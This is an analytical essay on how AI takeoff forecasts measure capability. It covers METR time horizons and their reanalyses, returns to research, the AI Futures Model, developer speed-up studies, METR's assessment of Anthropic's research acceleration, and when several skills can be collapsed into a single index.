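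The longest tasks are the weakest part of the suite. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest are estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

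When a model solves nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends mostly on how the fitted curve continues past the data. METR's original calculation included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, it reported that the change lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

### The November 2026 update

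METR's next revision, published on 20 November, covered public models and the skills that matter for AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, more open-ended tasks, and its own capability index, the MCI. Very long tasks are hard to measure by time, because somebody has to spend weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. A capability index like the ECI can include tasks that nobody has timed.

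The open-ended tasks test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did.

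Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because success may take months to recognise and experts may disagree about it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Two kinds of task are a small sample of work that requires judgement, and the result for the evaluations depends on how demanding METR's staff are. They might sometimes reject their human colleagues' proposals too. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, and this evidence suggests that a model can have a time horizon of many hours on software tasks and still be of little use for designing evaluations. A takeoff model that measures capability only by the software horizon would not capture this.

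### What a doubling is worth

METR draws its chart with task length on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether it is. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The usual method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

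log-odds of success = a − b · f(log t)

The number a is a model's ability and b is a slope that all the models share. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI, and the data determine its shape. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For these models, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 3. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

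Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was more than noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their curve was more accurate than the straight line on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the models that the flat stretch affects most.

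Despite this, equal distances on METR's chart may still be equal steps in ability. The same researchers also plotted each model's ability, a, directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost matched the horizons from the straight-line method, and matched them more closely than the corrected horizons did. The straight-line method uses a model's results on every task, so a local flat stretch barely affects it. The chart may therefore be a good picture of ability on software tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Its steps would then be equal in the same sense as steps on the ECI, which also depends on assuming a logistic curve.

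The label in minutes matters more if someone treats the horizon itself, rather than its logarithm, as the amount of capability. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the increase is 1.3, compared with 6.4 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which seems more believable.

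A likely reason is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Suppose a bug could be in any of ten places, and each added complication multiplies the number of places by ten. A programmer who checks them one at a time needs ten times as long for each added complication. A model that improves steadily, handling one more complication each year, would then have a time horizon that grows tenfold a year. The exponential chart would reflect how long people take to solve hard problems as much as how fast AI improves.

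### How firm the trend is

METR's method treats the human times as exact, but they are measurements with their own uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's experts were all faster or slower than typical by as much as individual people usually differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

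The doubling time is so stable because most of these errors affect short and long tasks alike. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out, because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes about ten doublings. If typical experts would need twice as long as METR's experts on the longest tasks, but the same time on the shortest, the true number is eleven, and the doubling time is about 9% shorter than it looks.

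The reanalysis keeps the tasks fixed, so it doesn't measure the effect of choosing different ones. METR's January 2026 revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, although most of the tasks stayed the same. The choice of tasks and starting year matters more to a forecaster than how the tasks are timed.

METR defends the measure mainly on the grounds that the trend is steep. When the horizon was doubling every seven months, a tenfold error in measuring it shifted the date of any milestone by only about two years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error shifts the date by one year. METR has also sacrificed some accuracy to keep the method simple enough for people to understand.

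That argument assumes that the trend continues. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. With the 228-task data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four reasonable curves that fit past horizons about equally well but give very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian add that even if someone built much longer tasks, difficulty might not keep rising with length in the same way, and there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, at a hundred hours.

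### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons outside its own software tasks. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizons for two skills double at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer by a fixed time. A horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and nearly four years if they double every seven months.

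A critic writing at Transformer, an AI publication, objects that these other estimates don't independently support the trend, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly artificial, and developers train their models for the same benchmarks. These shared errors could produce similar curves in every domain. The objection weakens the claim that all skills are improving at the same rate more than it weakens the claim that their levels differ.

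For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI difficulty on video-understanding tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, shows a moderate relationship. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, compared with 44% of those that take less than 30 minutes. Quick tasks can still be hard because they require an agent to see and click accurately. A model might do well at two-hour tasks of one kind and fail at ten-minute tasks of another, so an average horizon across both would misrepresent its ability at each.

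Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", which are ways real work tends to differ from tests. The average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still need a lot of repair before it is usable.

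### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how agents perform on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also cautioned that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't increase as much as its counts of code and experiments.

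OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, discusses what it calls the jagged frontier. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The agents' success evidently depends a great deal on the kind of task, whatever its length.

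The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data refute the usual forecasts. METR's suite can't measure the newest models well, so *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's figure (a 133-fold difference) and 9 minutes for Google's (177-fold). Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* would predict.

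Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The conversion is unreliable because its result depends heavily on the assumed number of ECI points per doubling of the horizon. For a model 20 points above the last one with a reliable horizon, 5 points per doubling gives a horizon 16 times longer, while 3.5 points gives one 52 times longer. The objection about Anthropic is hard to check from outside because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

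Impossible tasks could shorten an agent's 80% horizon far more than its 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible at every length, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon falls only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at every possible request, and the curve doesn't reach that success rate at any task length, so there would be no 80% horizon.

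A cut of this size would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about sixfold. The 15% is invented, but OpenAI's numbers fit the pattern. If the 12-minute 80% horizon and the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours describe roughly the same agents, their 50% horizon is about two hours, or ten times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the ratio was only 5.5. The agents' success rate at OpenAI seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if many failures had causes other than task length.

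The slow growth since June may have a similar explanation. OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so a one-hour task in October may have been harder than one in June. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, but it leaves out most of what makes the work messy. Naam is probably right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job that a laboratory can safely hand over, but his figures are weaker evidence that progress itself has been slow.

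A takeoff model would have to convert even an accurate internal horizon into a research speed-up. METR points out that this requires records of how people spend their time when working with AI, including time spent writing instructions, waiting for results and checking them. A better model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Its horizon would rise even though its users saved little time.

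## Takeoff models that run on research speed-up

A takeoff model that starts from the research speed-up doesn't need to convert from test scores or task lengths. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI research. At a speed-up of 2, a laboratory makes two years of progress in one. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the scale has a natural starting point. An AI system can be poor at chess or poetry and still speed up AI research.

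### An explosion without general intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) answered critics who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument needs only that some capacity, G, makes systems with more of it at least proportionately better at creating systems with G, and that people can build a system with more G than they have. If a large enough increase in G always raises another capacity that matters, H, then H rises too. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

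Suppose the first such system has 10% more G than its makers. It can then create a system with at least 10% more G than itself, and so on, so G rises a hundredfold within 49 generations. H can rise more slowly than G. If G must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, H does so within 73 generations.

This removes much of the ordering question. Models can rank differently on chess, law and poetry without harming the argument, as long as one capacity amplifies itself. But G still needs a ratio scale, because the argument depends on proportions. Chalmers concedes that for any intelligence measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, on which the argument fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent than a human.

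G also has to include every ability needed to create a better system. If creating one takes both programming and good judgement about experiments, programming ability alone may not amplify itself. One could define G as the ability to design AI systems, but no existing test measures that ability, so the link question becomes how to measure G. The argument, like Good's, doesn't specify how long each generation takes.

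The assumption of proportional gains could be false. Chalmers considers a case in which gains halve with each generation. A first gain of 10% then leads to a total gain of about 21%. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for such growth assumptions. The closest thing to a measurement of them is r, the returns to research.

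### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results in several fields. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% growth a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research input grew nearly 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5. For the whole American economy, with the Solow residual as A, the paper's estimates imply an r of only about 0.3.

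The chip figure is far above the threshold of 1, but that threshold doesn't apply to chips, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the number of chip designers.

Estimates for software lie on both sides of the threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, obtained about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For other software, such as image recognition, most of their estimates were above 1 but very uncertain. The survey by Erdil and colleagues covers both the simple ratio of growth rates and Bayesian inference, which can combine sparse data with prior expectations.

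When research input and software both grow at steady rates, the simple ratio gives r = λ/β but not λ and β separately, and the speed of a takeoff depends on both. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.36, r is still about 1.39, but each doubling takes 91% as long as the last. Estimating λ and β separately requires data from periods when research input grew unusually fast or slowly.

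In 2025 the research organisation Forethought used such estimates to forecast what would follow full automation of AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argued that r may well be above 1, so software progress might accelerate even without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* then gave r a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It combined this with guesses about the initial speed-up from automation and how far software can improve, and concluded that the explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

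"Years of progress at the recent pace" is a sensible unit for such a forecast because it doesn't require an agreed measure of capability. But the calculation still needs r, and most estimates of r for AI come from software efficiency.

### When research ability lags behind efficiency

Suppose software efficiency triples over some period while research input doubles. The returns to research are log 3 / log 2 = 1.58, well above the threshold. Suppose AI then takes over the research on a fixed stock of chips. If research ability rises in proportion to efficiency, the effective returns remain 1.58 and progress accelerates. If research ability rises only with the square root of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency brings half a doubling of research input. The effective returns are then 1.58 × 0.5 = 0.79, and progress slows.

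The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first tripling of efficiency takes 12 months in both cases.

| Tripling of efficiency | Proportional research ability | Square-root research ability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 13.9 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 16 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 18.5 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 21.3 months |
| Total | 31 months | 82 months |

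The two forecasts use the same history and the same r. They differ only in an exponent, whose borderline value is 0.63. Nobody can estimate this exponent from the growth of efficiency, but data on how much AI systems speed up research could be used to estimate it, at least for existing systems.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, represents this link in more detail than most. Its inputs include forecasts of how many human researchers a leading AI company employs and how much computation it has for training and experiments. In the model, effective compute determines two skills, coding and "research taste", which is the ability to choose experiments and learn from their results.

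The skills play different roles in the loop. Human and automated coding labour and the compute for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from each one. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the amount learned from each, and it improves software with diminishing returns. Better software raises effective compute, which starts the loop again.

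The original version used METR's time horizon only to place one milestone, the Automated Coder, defined as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The modeller chooses the horizon such a system would need and estimates how much effective compute reaching it would take.

That choice is largely a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one, and the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about seven months at the new pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

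The AI Futures Model includes two skills, coding ability and research taste, and both are functions of one scalar, effective compute. These functions can differ between simulations, but within a single simulation a company can't gain research taste without also gaining coding ability, or shift its effort from one to the other. Research taste is also measured as a scalar, by comparison with human researchers.

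In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) and company revenue as second and third ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues also started simulating the training runs needed to use software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

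A simplified version of the uplift method doesn't use effective compute. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an AI system that doesn't help has an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

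The result depends heavily on today's uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff was 4. The other two inputs stay the same in this table.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

By contrast, raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the milestone by less than four months. Forecasters would therefore gain more from measuring the present speed-up accurately than from debating what full automation of coding would look like.

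The growth rate came mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. If employees always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the starting value isn't. The forecasters each used their own inputs and weights for the three methods, and their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland).

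### Speed-ups among developers

Early measurements gave little sign of a speed-up. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they felt that they had worked faster (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but came to distrust its results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably missing from the data, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Lifland and colleagues summarise the speed-up estimates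 as between 1.04 and 1.2.

Surveys avoid the need to find people who will work without AI, but they depend on people's judgement of their own productivity. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answer ranged from a 1.4-fold to a 2-fold increase, depending on the question. The median reported increase in speed was 3-fold. METR had expected speed to increase more than value, since people can do many more tasks with AI that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, about when the first experiment found a slowdown. The two groups did different work, but the experiment had already shown that developers can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up.

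Counts of output are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. If research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times the code means 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the condition about quality is demanding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity by more than they raised software output, partly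 because colleagues needed longer to review the code.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these studies measure people's work, but a takeoff model also needs an estimate of how much faster AI itself improves as a result. METR published such an estimate for Anthropic in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

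METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

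Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and then continued at the old rate.

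A speed-up depends on the units used to measure capability, even though it is a ratio. METR's figure of 1.9 is a ratio of slopes on an index, and it is valid only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024. If recent points represented a quarter less progress, the speed-up would be 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the most recent part of the scale the least reliable.

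METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR reports that the company made them to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its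 future access to companies.

Such estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, but the uncertainty is too large for any measurement to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

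The public evidence supports some acceleration at Anthropic, but it is much weaker on whether the factor is 1.4 or 2. The evidence on how much of the acceleration is due to AI is mainly METR's judgement.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling overall progress requires much more than double the research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure.

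If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If it used to supply half of the growth, it has to triple for total growth to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

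Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute keeps growing at its previous rate, a two- to threefold acceleration would require 4 to 9 times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, sustaining that acceleration for several months would require perhaps 10 times the labour. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

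These multiples refer to speed, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would help less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to define a "4x serial labor acceleration". A company has reached this level if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having staff who do everything four times as fast without AI. According to the article, it was very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with Mythos.

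Cotra's result depends strongly on the weight given to labour. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast, the equal weights imply a labour speed-up of 2.5², or 6.3. A labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would give 3.7, and an exponent of 0.3 would give 21. Experiment compute may also have grown faster than its old trend. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers it a likely driver of the acceleration, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, the labour speed-up would fall from 6.3 to 3.1.

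"Research speed-up" can therefore mean a factor of 2, 3 or 10 for the same company in the same month, depending on whether it refers to capability, algorithms or labour. A modeller who puts the capability factor into an equation written for labour will badly underestimate AI's contribution.

### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the findings to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the extra progress to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the group's, had put the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

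Based on several methods, they now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
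| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

To get the earliest date, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a standard way to update a model, but it works best when the observation was reasonably likely under the model. Here the date depends on a few unusual runs, and an important part of the model may be wrong. Keeping only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had not predicted the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

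Whether the world is ahead of or behind the scenario *AI 2027* also depends on the measure. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. Yet the speed-up of 1.7 in November was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the difference may be real acceleration during the autumn. But the scenario also specifies how much speed-up comes with each level of capability, and if those figures are too low, the world could be behind on capability while ahead on speed-up.

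In the method based on ECI points, Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional ECI point has recently multiplied the research speed-up by a larger factor than earlier points did. If so, the relationship between the index and research output has changed within about a year. They extrapolate this change in a straight line, which assumes that the relationship changes steadily instead of staying fixed, and a year of data can do little to test that assumption.

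The forecasts also go beyond AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a slower takeoff often accept that AI will automate this research, but think that developers will have to collect data in other fields before AI can progress there. Even an accurate measure of the speed-up in AI research would not settle that disagreement.

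## Takeoff models with several skills

People who doubt that faster AI research will soon bring progress in every other field expect AI skills to improve at different rates. A single number cannot represent these differences. The same problem arises within AI research. It requires programming, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and a system might improve quickly at one of these and slowly at another.

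### When one number is enough

In 1947 the economist Wassily Leontief worked out when a single index can replace several inputs in an equation without changing its predictions. Suppose that research output is R = F(c, j, K), where c is an AI system's coding skill, j is its judgement about research and K is the laboratory's compute. We can rewrite this as

R = G(A, K), with A = H(c, j)

only if the exchange rate between coding and judgement doesn't depend on K. The exchange rate is the amount of extra judgement that makes up for losing one unit of coding. It may vary with the levels of the two skills, but it has to be the same for a laboratory with a thousand chips as for one with a million. This condition is called separability.

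A single capability score can easily fail to rank systems correctly when output depends on several skills. Suppose that output is the number of experiments multiplied by judgement, which determines how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. Coding skill and compute each cap the number of experiments. System P can code 100 experiments a week and has a judgement of 2, while System Q can code only 20 but has a judgement of 5. With enough compute for 100 experiments a week, P's output is 200 and Q's is 100, but with enough for only 20, P's output falls to 40 and Q's stays at 100.

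| Compute available | Output with P | Output with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for 20 experiments a week | 40 | 100 |
| Enough for 100 experiments a week | 200 | 100 |

Q is better for a laboratory with little compute and P for one with plenty, so no single A can rank them.

In the 1960s, the economist Franklin Fisher studied when the capital of many firms can be added up into one quantity, and concluded that it hardly ever can. Suppose that each firm has its own kind of machine, doubling all inputs doubles output, and workers move to wherever they produce most. The machines can then be added up only if one firm's machine is always worth a fixed number of another's. Effective compute relies on a similar assumption, that a better algorithm is always worth a fixed multiple of compute. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the multiple grows with scale.

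Takeoff modellers often assume separability anyway because it lets them use old data. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into a single scalar called R&D effort. They acknowledge that this essentially assumes all the inputs interact with existing algorithms in the same way. This assumption lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve.

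One number can also be enough without separability if two skills always rise in proportion, because a modeller who knows one of them also knows the other.

### How an average hides a bottleneck

Even when separability holds, the modeller has to find the right index. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of coding (c) and judgement (j), 2/(1/c + 1/j). One number is then enough, but it has to be the harmonic mean. A forecaster who uses the geometric mean, √(c·j), will make large errors.

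| Coding | Judgement | Geometric mean | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 1 | 14.1 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 2 | 14.1 | 3.92 |

The first two systems have the same geometric mean, but the lopsided one produces only a fifth as much research as the other. Doubling its coding adds 0.5% to its output, while doubling its judgement adds 98%. If judgement stays at 1, output stays below 2 however much coding improves.

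Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 for the geometric mean and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. When it is below 1, the scarce skill limits output, while above 1, enough of one skill can make up for a complete lack of the other.

### Skills that improve one another

Suppose next that each skill helps the other grow. Each year, coding grows by 0.5 times its own level plus 0.5 times judgement's level. Judgement grows by 0.1 times coding's level plus 0.2 times its own. Both start at 1.

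In the first year coding doubles, while judgement rises by only 30%. But as coding grows relative to judgement, it contributes more to judgement. Eventually both grow at 62% a year, with coding about 4.2 times as high as judgement, so one number is enough to describe them.

If we remove the 0.1, so that better coding no longer improves judgement, judgement grows at 20% a year and coding eventually at 50%. The ratio of coding to judgement then keeps rising, so a modeller has to track both.

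| Year | Coding, linked | Judgement, linked | Coding, link removed | Judgement, link removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 210 | 51.7 | 143 | 6.2 |

After five years, coding is only 12% higher with the link than without it, so a coding benchmark would barely distinguish the two cases. But if output is the harmonic mean, it passes 20 in year 7 with the link and in year 13 without it.

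The linked system settles into a growth rate of 0.62, which mathematicians call the dominant eigenvalue of the four coefficients. Cunningham and colleagues use a related test from work by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The coefficients in this test are elasticities, and progress accelerates without outside help if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

The test for whether algorithms, data and chips can together keep accelerating also works for skills. Suppose that a 1% increase in either coding or judgement makes that skill improve 0.6% faster and the other 0.5% faster. Neither skill could keep accelerating alone, because 0.6 is below 1, but the two could together, because the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If coding stopped helping judgement, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.6 and progress would slow.

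### Weak links in the economy

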